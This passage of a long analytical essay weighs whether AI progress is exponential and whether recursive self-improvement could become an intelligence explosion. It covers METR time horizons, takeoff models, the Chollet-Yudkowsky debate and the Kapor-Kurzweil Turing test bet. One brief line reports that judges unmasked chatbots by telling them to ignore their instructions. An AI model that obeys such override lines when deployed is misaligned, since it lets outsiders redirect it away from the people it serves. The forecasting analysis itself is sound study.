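Modis treats the longer doubling time as a hint that the curve was already bending, though he concedes it isn't proof. A doubling time that changed once and then held for decades is equally consistent with exponential growth whose rate was poorly estimated at first.

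Moore's law describes what the chip industry achieved, and no physical principle guarantees it. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who thought the law might be no more than a set of industry expectations and goals. If chip makers plan for a doubling and spend whatever it takes, the regular curve partly reflects their determination and money. Kurzweil instead considers the law one case of a deeper evolutionary process. Isaac's explanation makes it harder to apply the curve to a field that has no such shared plan.

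Moore did not expect his law to last. Modis quotes him as saying that "no physical thing can continue to change exponentially forever" and that the end would come around 2015. Transistor counts kept rising after that, though chip makers took longer to develop each generation. Moore was right that growth would get harder, but his end date was somewhat early, as is common in forecasts of limits.

Moore also doubted that anything would replace silicon. In a 2005 interview he called electronics a fundamental technology that nobody was likely to replace directly, because making one tiny machine is different from connecting billions of them. This is a practical objection to Kurzweil's sixth paradigm, and the last two decades have supported it.

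When Gordon Moore gave IEEE Spectrum his doubts about the singularity in 2008, he talked about fingers and the other things besides intellect that evolution has given people. Zorpette and Horgan printed nothing from him about transistors or the limits of exponential growth. People who say Moore rejected the singularity because exponentials end are combining two statements he made on different occasions.

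The reason he did give is also a weak argument against an intelligence explosion, because he granted that machines might surpass people intellectually. I. J. Good's chain of improvement requires only machines that are better at designing machines, which is an intellectual task. Poor dexterity might slow such machines down in building a factory, but it would not stop them from writing better software.

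### Brooks on borrowed exponentials

Rodney Brooks accepts that some technologies improve exponentially. In 2004 he wrote an article called "The Other Exponentials", about technologies besides computer chips that were improving at a startling rate. In 2017 he criticized people for assuming such growth without checking whether anything sustains it.

Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, wrote of "hysteria" about how powerful AI would become and how quickly. A shorter version, published a month later in MIT Technology Review as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, begins with the forecaster Roy Amara's adage that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Another of the seven errors concerns exponentials. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology executive, discusses these errors on his blog and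 quotes a definition of the "sin of exponentialism" as arguing without good grounds that some other process will follow a law like Moore's.

Brooks uses Apple's iPod to show that growth can end for lack of demand long before it reaches a physical limit. The storage in a $400 iPod grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. If it had doubled every year after that, the 2017 model would have held about 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Customers had room for all their music and photographs, so they had no reason to pay for more.

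Brooks applied the same thought to AI. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had suddenly improved AI systems' abilities, but it had taken thirty years to develop, and he considered it an isolated event. More such events might come, but no law governs how often.

Brooks's warning about method is sound, but it proved a poor guide to the years that followed. AI improved fairly regularly after 2017, partly because companies found that larger networks with more data and computing power gave better results. Companies also had a reason to continue, because customers would pay for more capable models, whereas they wouldn't pay for more music storage. The iPod would be a better comparison if people stopped wanting more intelligent software, but there is little sign of that.

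### Why test scores always flatten

Many direct measurements of AI don't settle whether progress is exponential or follows an S-curve, because they have a maximum score. As test scores approach 100 percent, their curve must flatten, regardless of how the underlying ability changes.

Suppose an AI system's odds of solving a problem start at 1 to 999 and double every year without end. Its expected score follows the earlier S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000, divided by ten to give a percentage. The score is 3 percent after five years, 51 percent after ten and 97 percent after fifteen. After that it barely rises, although the odds keep doubling. Sceptics who see the flat end as a plateau in ability and enthusiasts who see the steep middle as a sudden leap are both mistaken.

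The research group Epoch AI tries to address this problem by combining many easy and hard tests on a single scale. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's Capabilities Index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023. Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) lists a score of 167 for OpenAI's current flagship. The rise has been close to a straight line since late 2024.

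Progress that follows a straight line on this index can be exponential in another unit. Epoch uses the same logistic formula to relate a model's score on a test to the difference between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. A steady gain in index points therefore multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor each year. Anyone who calls AI progress exponential should name the unit.

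### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a research group that tests AI models, chose time as its unit because a length of time has no upper limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each of 170 tasks, which range from small pieces of software work to research problems that take about eight hours. METR gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a logistic curve of success against task length for each model. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A one-hour horizon means that the model completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

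The researchers then plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. Later models improved faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though a correction that March lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time.

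METR's January table lists a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because even a test with no formal maximum needs enough long tasks to challenge the best models.

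*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical critique published in October 2026, reproduces METR's exponential and then fits other models to the same data, one of which predicts success on the tasks better overall. It also reports that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, compared METR's chart with the Keeling Curve, the famous record of carbon dioxide in the air. The comparison suits the chart's influence better than its precision, because carbon dioxide has the same unit everywhere, whereas a time horizon depends on which tasks the researchers chose.

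### Fitting an S-curve to the same data

METR's researchers warned in an appendix that the first part of a logistic curve looks very much like an exponential. Without evidence of levelling off, they wrote, it is "essentially impossible" to predict whether or when a plateau will come.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 leading models in METR's data and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025. A logistic reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, so this curve implied that horizons would level off at about twice their mid-2025 level, or a few hours. The next models far exceeded that. Astral Codex Ten's reply in May, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, puts the paper first in a "hall of fame" of premature S-curve forecasts, ahead of official forecasts that kept expecting solar power growth to level off.

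The S-curve fitted by Ge and colleagues had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured the error on the horizons themselves, while METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons. On the plain scale, the error depends almost entirely on the few newest models, which have horizons of hours rather than seconds or minutes, so the comparison favors a curve that follows the last few points closely. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that they had tested the S-curve only on the data they had fitted it to. They offered it as a plausible alternative and did not claim to have refuted METR.

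Their second model is more interesting, because it puts the dispute between Kurzweil and Modis into a formula. They treated a model's ability as the product of two S-curves. One stands for the basic language model, and the other for "reasoning", the training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. They also proved a general result about a product of k such curves, spaced evenly in time:

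f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Before the first curve bends, all k factors are growing, and the product grows like e^(kx). Each time a factor levels off, the growth rate falls by a step, and after the last one the product stays flat. Overlapping S-curves can therefore look like one long exponential, as Kurzweil says, but only while people keep adding new ones. The formula doesn't determine how many breakthroughs remain, and Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the field.

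They put the midpoint for basic models in November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026. They estimate that this forecast would stay close to METR's until about July 2026 and then level off. According to the October critique, METR's published series ends with Claude Mythos in May. By then growth had already outpaced the original trend, in which doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 214 minutes would have given about seven hours by March 2026, when METR tested Mythos. But METR ran out of tasks just before the two forecasts diverge, so the data cannot show whether growth slowed that summer.

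Astral Codex Ten suggests that people who don't understand what drives a trend should expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. For the current era of ever-larger models, which most people date from 2019, this rule gives another seven years or so, with a 22 percent chance (1 − 7/9) that the trend ends within two. The calculation relies on a strong assumption. In another of the essay's examples, the airspeed record rose for some seventy years through several kinds of engine, but it has not changed since reaching about 3,500 kilometres an hour in 1976. Applied that year, the same rule would have predicted several more decades of faster aircraft.

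The essay recommends forecasting from a model of the causes, and using the rule only as a last resort. For aircraft, an engineer could have worked out the limits of the engines, and an economist could have seen that no government would pay for the next kind. For AI, forecasters can estimate how fast companies will build data centres and how quickly algorithms will improve. Those who make such estimates think the present pace can last a few more years. What happens after that depends partly on how much AI research the systems can do themselves.

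## Could software that improves itself run away?

Until recently, people did nearly all the research behind each new AI system, so the pace of progress depended on how many researchers there were and what computers they had. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the work of improving the next AI systems. I. J. Good expected this to cause what he called an "intelligence explosion". Several engineers who reject the singularity accept that machines will help design machines, but deny that the process would run away.

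### Good's argument and its unstated premise

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, made his case in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
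3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, which is the explosion.

Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

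The definition compares the machine with one person, but building an AI system takes a large team using tools that many other people made. A machine could surpass every individual and still achieve less than its builders did together, though running many copies of it could make up for that. The fourth step also depends on Good's unstated premise that each improvement makes the next no harder. If each one makes the next harder, the machines may keep improving, but every doubling of their ability will take longer than the last.

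### A model of self-improvement

A simple equation shows how much depends on this premise:

dA/dt = A^p

A is an AI's ability to do AI research, t is time, and A starts at 1. A machine with twice the ability does twice as much research in a given time. If each further unit of ability takes the same amount of research, ability grows in proportion to itself and p equals 1. If each unit takes more research than the last, p is below 1, and if it takes less, p is above 1. Good assumes, without saying so, that p is at least 1.

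| Time | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 11 | 36 | about 22,000 | – |

At p = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. At p = 1, growth is exponential, as in the simpler of Kurzweil's 2001 models. At p = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so growth is hyperbolic. No real machine becomes infinitely able, so in practice ability would rise very quickly until something the equation leaves out, such as electricity, ran short.

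The equation leaves the unit of time open, so p alone doesn't determine how fast ability grows. With p = 1 and a unit of one month, ability would multiply more than 160,000-fold in a year. With p = 1.5 and a unit of ten years, it would only quadruple in the first decade, and the explosion would come at the end of the second. Even at p = 0.5 ability never levels off, so showing that p is low does not show that machines will stay below human ability. The value of p mostly affects the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A fast takeoff would last days to months, and a slow one years or longer. John Carmack, for one, does not expect a fast takeoff.

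The dispute is largely about p, though not everyone puts it in those terms. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more ability a system gains when it uses its ability to improve itself. Machine-learning researchers were split before large language models arrived. In a survey published in 2017, 29 percent thought Good's argument was probably right in broad terms, 50 percent thought it probably wrong, and 21 percent put the chances at about even.

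### Two attempts to estimate the returns

Chess gives one reason to expect a low p. The computing power behind chess programs has grown exponentially, while their ratings have risen closer to linearly. If machine design were similar, and the rate of improvement depended only on the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence after a time T would grow like T log(T), according to a post in CITP's series on the singularity. That is barely faster than linear growth and close to p = 0 in the table. The philosopher David Thorstad cites similar evidence, according to Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his case against the singularity: a study by Thompson and colleagues (2022), which found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains.

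But a chess rating, like Epoch's index, is logarithmic: a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one at any level of play. Good's argument depends on how much sooner a better machine finds the next improvement, which a rating doesn't measure. The CITP post also concedes that nobody knows whether designing machines resembles chess in this respect.

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Ramez Naam, a computer scientist who spent years at Microsoft, works through a case where self-improvement stalls. He supposes that the work needed to design an intelligence grows with the square of that intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could then design a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself. The next improvement would be only 19 percent, and the gains would keep shrinking, adding up to a single doubling.

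Naam's ceiling also depends on the assumption that each AI redoes the whole design from scratch in the same amount of time. If each AI can build on the design it inherits, the same square law gives p = 0, which means steady growth with no ceiling. That growth would not be an explosion either, but it would take the machines well past Naam's limit. AI developers do both, since they usually train a new model from scratch but keep the code, data and knowledge from earlier ones.

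### The complexity brake

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist who worked for him, replied in 2011 to Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045. In effect, they argued that p is low because knowledge gets harder to extend. As people understand a natural system more deeply, they need ever more specialised knowledge and ever more complicated theories. They called this the "complexity brake". In the passages reprinted in *Existential risk from AI*, they compare brain science with fusion and cancer research, where insights come unpredictably between long stretches of slow laboratory work.

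They thought the brake mattered for AI because someone has to supply the software. AI Impacts lists three routes to that software in their argument: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding was far off because the brain isn't built like a computer, which has billions of identical transistors. In a passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they wrote that evolution had shaped every structure in the brain over millions of years to do a particular thing.

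Kurzweil replied within about a week in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had apparently not read the book he was criticising and cited only the 2001 essay. His more substantial argument concerns the size of the brain's design. Ridley, who finds it persuasive, reports Kurzweil's later estimate that the brain grows from about 25 million bytes of information in the genome. A description that small can't specify trillions of connections one by one, so much of the brain must consist of a few patterns repeated many times, which scientists could learn once and apply everywhere.

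The reply answers the claim that every structure is unique, but it doesn't show that the brain is easy to understand. A short description can produce something very hard to master. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet people have studied the game for thousands of years without exhausting it. The genome also works only inside a living cell, and a brain learns much of what it knows after birth.

AI then advanced without anyone settling the argument about the brain. Engineers built AI from scratch by training large neural networks, without a detailed theory of how people think. Allen and Greaves had underestimated this approach, as had Good, who wrote that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both.

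The general idea of a brake is still plausible, because it can apply to AI research as well as to brain science. Companies have used rapidly growing amounts of computing power and many more researchers to make recent progress. Allen and Greaves would expect progress to stay steady only while the effort behind it multiplies. The growing effort also fits a milder explanation, that companies spend more because each improvement earns them more.

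### Hawkins on the limits of computers

Jeff Hawkins applied his 2008 argument about resources to machines that design machines. He argued that a self-improving system would still run into the limits on how big and fast computers can be. It would reach the same place as any other system and "just get there a bit faster".

Hawkins's argument puts a ceiling on A but doesn't determine p. Ability could grow explosively for a while and then stop, so the outcome depends on how high the ceiling is, which Hawkins didn't estimate. A 200-megawatt data centre uses ten million times as much power as the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, so physics seems to leave a good deal of room above human intelligence. Timing also matters more than the words "a bit faster" suggest, because people could do far more to prepare for such machines in decades than in months.

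He also made a better argument, quoted by Zorpette and Horgan, that intelligence is "largely defined by experience and training, not just by brain size or algorithms". If so, a machine could design a better successor, but that successor would start untrained and still have to learn about the world. This delay is real, since today's AI systems need long and expensive training runs, although a better design can also learn from less experience.

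### Chollet: intelligence needs a world around it

François Chollet, the software engineer who created Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, developed the same idea at length. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he argued that scientific progress is linear even though science builds on its own results and employs exponentially more people. He thought a self-improving AI would soon stagnate unless people gave it exponentially growing computing resources, and that even then its progress might be only linear.

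An example shows how both can happen. Suppose each step of progress takes twice as much work as the one before. If the research effort doubles every year, science moves forward one step a year. Now suppose an AI works alone and gains the same amount of speed at each step, so it is twice as fast on the second step as on the first, and ten times as fast on the tenth. If its first step takes a year, the fifth takes about three years and the tenth about fifty.

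This suggests a way to test Chollet's view against Good's. AI companies have been increasing their computing power exponentially, so steady progress is compatible with Chollet's view. Good's intelligence explosion would require progress to speed up by more than the growth in computing power and staff can explain.

In a November 2017 essay, Chollet gave reasons to doubt that intelligence could grow on its own. He argued that a mind develops only together with a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, he wrote, and children who grow up in the wild without human culture never acquire language. He added that even the most intelligent people have not taken over the world, and that it took a whole civilisation, with its books, computers and institutions, to begin building AI. He expected AI to contribute to civilisation's progress without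 changing its pace, as earlier tools had, arguing that whenever one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay almost passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that Chollet's reasons failed to rule out an intelligence explosion, without trying to prove that one would happen.

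One of those reasons was the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Chollet took this to mean that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky replied that the real world is full of patterns and contains only a tiny selection of all possible problems. He illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, which someone can use to predict a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives this probability of heads on the next throw:

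(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, for example, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 chance of heads on the next throw. A fixed guess of 73 percent is better for a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time, but Laplace's rule does nearly as well after a few hundred throws, and it also works for other coins. It is more general in a useful sense, even though it doesn't help with a perfectly random sequence. Aaronson, who was annoyed by Chollet's essay but found some valuable criticisms in it, also dismissed Chollet's use of the theorem. The critics are right about this, and Chollet's case is better without the theorem.

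Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, against the claim that minds need a long upbringing. It learned Go in three days by playing against itself, without studying human games, and surpassed human knowledge of the game. This shows that a machine can sometimes replace centuries of shared human experience with its own practice. But Go has exact rules, and a computer can determine the winner at the end of each game, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. AI research falls in between, because a computer can test a piece of code quickly, but a large training run takes months.

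Yudkowsky also asked why Chollet's arguments wouldn't rule out people being much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have bodies and environments too, and none has built a rocket, yet people have walked on the Moon. The comparison defeats any claim that the most intelligent humans mark the limit of intelligence, but it is less useful on speed. People with brains like ours lived for many thousands of years before anyone built a rocket, because knowledge had to accumulate first, which was much of Chollet's point.

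Chollet and Yudkowsky partly agree about the record of science. Chollet wrote that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, even though the effort had grown. Yudkowsky broadly accepted this for recent history but blamed human institutions and brains. Every new scientist has to start learning from nothing, whereas computers can copy knowledge from each other. That is a real advantage, but it removes only some of the obstacles, because copying knowledge doesn't make the remaining discoveries easier if they are harder to make.

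Yudkowsky had a stronger case against Chollet's claim that no complex system in the real world grows exponentially. The world economy has done so for two centuries, and over a longer period its growth has accelerated. The economist Robin Hanson estimates that it doubled every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers and about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. That pattern looks more like p above 1 than below it. But these figures measure economic output, while Chollet was judging the importance of discoveries. Yudkowsky and Chollet can both be right, because a steady series of discoveries may raise output by a constant percentage each year.

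### Can thinking replace computing?

The part of the exchange most useful for judging AI research today is about bottlenecks. Chollet claimed that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same. He guessed that progress might speed up fifty-fold, but only five-fold at most if the computers became a thousand times faster and the researchers stayed the same.

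Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, if a share s of the work takes no time and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job gets faster by a factor of 1 / (1 − s). To get fifty-fold progress from faster thinking, thinking has to account for about 98 percent of the time. To get five-fold progress from faster computers, waiting for computers has to account for about 80 percent. Thinking and waiting can't both take up that much of the same fixed routine. Yudkowsky's guesses are consistent only if computers delay research much less than his upper limit allows, or if fast-thinking researchers can change the routine. He expected them to change it by running smaller experiments that finish sooner.

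It is still unsettled how far clever thinking can replace large experiments. If it can largely replace them, p could be high even when computing power grows slowly. If it can do little to replace them, the supply of chips and electricity limits the whole process, however intelligent the researchers are.

Chollet has since put his position more mildly. In *François Chollet*, an interview excerpt from AI Podcast, he said that recursive self-improvement "is absolutely a real thing" and that one can speed up any kind of problem-solving, but that bottlenecks usually prevent an explosion. Yudkowsky had replied to an essay about the "impossibility" of an intelligence explosion, but Chollet's website lists it as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He still describes the idea there as a profound misunderstanding. He takes AI itself seriously. The same page lists algorithms for general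 intelligence among his main interests, and he co-founded Ndea, a company that works on them.

### How much AI research does AI do?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, meaning that it does the work under human supervision. The figure was under 1 percent in February. Anthropic is an interested party, and it used its own models to make the ratings, so the models were assessing their own work.

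Even if the ratings are accurate, they measure how much of the work AI does and leave open how much faster the research goes. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace. Amdahl's law shows why the two findings are compatible:

| Share of the work that takes no time | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26 percent | 1.35 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times |

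If the work Claude led took no time, and everything else took as long as before, the research would go only about a third faster. This is an example of the bottleneck Chollet describes, with people and training runs as the slow part. The real effect could be smaller, because supervising Claude takes time, or larger, because researchers may try many more ideas once each one takes less work.

The same table shows why it is risky to rely on bottlenecks to prevent a runaway. The speed-up stays modest until AI does nearly all the work and then rises steeply, so a slow pace at 26 percent is weak evidence about the pace at 95 percent. The jump from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months also doesn't show when AI will reach 95 percent. Growth in the share has to slow as it nears 100 percent, and the remaining tasks may be the hardest for machines, such as choosing which questions to study.

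Anthropic's figures cover only half a year and do not determine p. Estimating p would require separating AI's contribution from the growth in computing power and staff, then checking whether each improvement brought the next one sooner. METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete doesn't determine p either, because its doublings sped up while companies were also spending far more.

### "We are now in the singularity"

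Several heads of technology companies nevertheless announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, both did so in July. In August Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, dated its start to 1 January 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and spoke of being in the "foothills" of the singularity.

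A year earlier, Altman had written in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that the takeoff had started. He called the use of AI to speed up AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and he distinguished it from a system that updates its own code without human help. The single exponential in his July statement corresponds to p = 1. Someone can accept everything Altman described and still deny that Good's explosion is under way, because in an explosion each doubling would take less time than the last.

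Clark's claim is easier to check, because his company measures the process. The rising share of research led by Claude supports the view that recursive self-improvement has started, but without a sustained doubling of pace, it doesn't show that the process is running away. Grady Booch, a software engineer who helped create UML, a standard notation for software design, has complained that the word "singularity" is too imprecise and too loaded with hopes and fears for rational discussion. The announcements of 2026 support his point about imprecision, since they use the word for quite different amounts of change.

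The speakers also have money at stake. Altman, Musk, Clark and Hassabis lead or helped to found companies that sell AI, which is expensive to develop, so they benefit from investors' confidence. Stripe handles payments for many AI companies. The speakers also see unreleased systems and internal results that outsiders don't, so their financial interest is a reason to ask for the measurements rather than to ignore what they say. In the prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic called "dramatically accelerated AI progress" imminent. A company can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, so it has some reason to be careful, but "imminent" doesn't commit it to a date.

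## Is human-like machine intelligence plausible?

Good's argument doesn't require machines to think, feel or talk as people do, so whether they ever will is a separate question. Torvalds expected only specialised tools, and Moore doubted that machines would match everything evolution has given people. Mitch Kapor, who designed the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3, had a similar doubt, and in 2002 he bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029.

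### The terms of the bet

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 as a substitute for asking whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the judge that they are human. If judges can't reliably tell which is which, the machine passes. Turing left much of the procedure open, including how skilled the judges should be.

Kapor and Kurzweil had to be more specific, because $20,000 depended on it. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that Kapor co-founded, if he wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he loses. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. The rules, as Kurzweil (2002) gives them in *A wager on the Turing test*, work like this:

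1. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat, and together they choose a third member with views between theirs.
2. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know.
3. Each judge interviews the computer and each of the three foils by text chat for two hours. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all.
4. Each judge labels every candidate human or machine, and the computer must fool at least two of the three judges.
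5. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils.

The computer has to meet both conditions, and it is allowed to invent a life story. The rules also define a human as someone who has not used a machine to enhance their intelligence, even one outside the body. In 2002 that excluded almost nobody, but by 2029 the committee may have to decide whether a judge who works with a chatbot every day counts as human under the rules.

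Even a perfect imitator could fail through bad luck. Suppose the judges can't tell the computer from the people, so each of them ranks the four at random and labels the lowest one a machine. The computer then passes a trial 56 percent of the time. A test session consists of at least three such trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass, so the committee could decide the bet by setting that number. In a three-trial session, the perfect imitator succeeds 92 percent of the time if it needs to pass only one trial, but 18 percent of the time if it must pass all three.

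### A life that nobody wrote down

In *Bet 1*, Kapor (2002) could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admission test, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because both depend on recalling facts. He thought conversation was different because a judge can ask about anything in human experience and can jump between subjects to see whether the candidate connects them.

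Kapor's main argument was that people have bodies, senses and feelings, and that these shape what they think and say. A computer has none of them, so a smart judge could expose it by asking about the most human experiences. Kapor anticipated the reply that a computer could read about such experiences. He answered that most knowledge of this kind is tacit, meaning that people have it but can't put it into words, so it isn't in the books. He thought a machine that had scanned a whole library would be an idiot savant and that a judge would notice this.

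He also doubted that the brain is a computer in any deep sense. Scientists had earlier compared it to a telephone switchboard, and he expected them to abandon the computer metaphor too. The brain works closely with the hormones that regulate emotion, and in 2002 nobody knew whether information processing alone could account for a conscious mind.

Kurzweil agreed that emotion was the hardest part of the test. He called it the cutting edge of human intelligence, but he thought engineers could copy it because it is something the brain does. A machine only has to react convincingly to emotion to pass, so he saw no need to settle whether it feels anything. He also thought no objective test of consciousness was possible. He proposed giving the machine a virtual body to make up for its lack of a physical one, since a body is easier to copy than a brain.

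He based his forecast on the exponential trends he had described the year before, which he applied to brain scanning as well as computer chips. He predicted that scientists would work out the principles of each brain region and engineers would build machines on those principles. The machines would then learn by reading. He expected scanners the size of blood cells to be travelling through the brain's capillaries within 20 to 25 years.

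No such scanners exist, and language models owe little to brain scans. They learn mostly from text, a method Kapor said would fail. Kurzweil had planned reading as a later stage, but the models learned language itself that way. So Kurzweil may win the bet even though he was wrong about the method. Language models have also tested Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge more directly than he could have expected.

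### The Turing test of 2025

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two cognitive scientists, released the best-known version of that trial in March 2025. The journal PNAS published it in May 2026, with an additional, longer experiment, as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Each participant chatted on a split screen with a person and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then decided which was the person. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 paid online workers, and analysed 1,023 games with a median of eight messages.

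Some of the language models received only a brief instruction to convince the participant that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that follows fixed rules. The table shows how often participants took each system for the human. Random guessing would give a figure of about 50 percent.

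| AI system | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the humans did. This could happen because participants were comparing each conversation with their own idea of how people and machines talk, and a machine can match their idea of a person better than a particular person does. ELIZA's low scores show that participants weren't simply guessing. Even so, about a quarter of the online workers chose ELIZA over a person, and some of them said it was too rude to be an AI.

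The study counts against Kapor's advice to the judge. Asking about human experience was one of the least effective ways to identify the machine. Participants did best when they typed nonsense or told the system to ignore its instructions. Jones and Bergen suggest that questions about experience worked poorly because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their face. People have evidently written enough about much of what Kapor called tacit for a machine to imitate it, at least for a few minutes and in front of untrained judges.

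The persona's effect is harder for Kurzweil to explain. He had written that no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence would get a machine through a properly designed test. But a page of instructions about slang raised GPT-4.5's overall score from 36 to 73 percent without making the model more intelligent. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks alone can't be enough, because the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. That is a fair reply to anyone who says the models are only a modern ELIZA. But it doesn't show that the five-minute test measures intelligence, and they lean towards calling it a test of humanlikeness.

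### Why the bet is still open

In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria criticised the original study because participants played both judge and witness in different rounds, had only a few minutes, and earned nothing extra for a correct answer. They ran their own test with a bonus and a short quiz on the instructions. When judges had two minutes with a single chat partner, 44 percent recognised an AI pretending to be a person. With five minutes, two partners to compare and a bonus, 71 percent did.

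The comparison has weaknesses too. Rahimov and his co-authors changed several things at once, so it is unclear which one helped. They had only 72 judges across the two conditions, and their model had about one billion parameters, against 405 billion for the Llama model in the San Diego study. But they also cite an earlier experiment in which judges could chat for as long as they liked and identified GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, 97 percent of the time.

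Jones and Bergen's 15-minute experiment partly addresses the complaint about time. Participants still could not pick out the human, and conversations had a median of 22 messages. Llama's score among online workers fell from 65 to 56 percent, but with about 150 games in each group, a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

Kapor and Kurzweil's judges would have two hours with each candidate, eight times as long as the study's participants had. A difference too small to notice in a short chat can become obvious in that time. Suppose that, starting from even odds, each answer improves a judge's odds of being right by only 2 percent. After 11 answers, about what a participant received in 15 minutes, the judge would be right 55 percent of the time. At the same pace, a two-hour interview would bring 88 answers, and the judge would be right 85 percent of the time. This assumes the judge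 reads the evidence correctly. The study's participants tended to prefer GPT-5 to the real person, and people who look for the wrong signs won't improve with practice alone.

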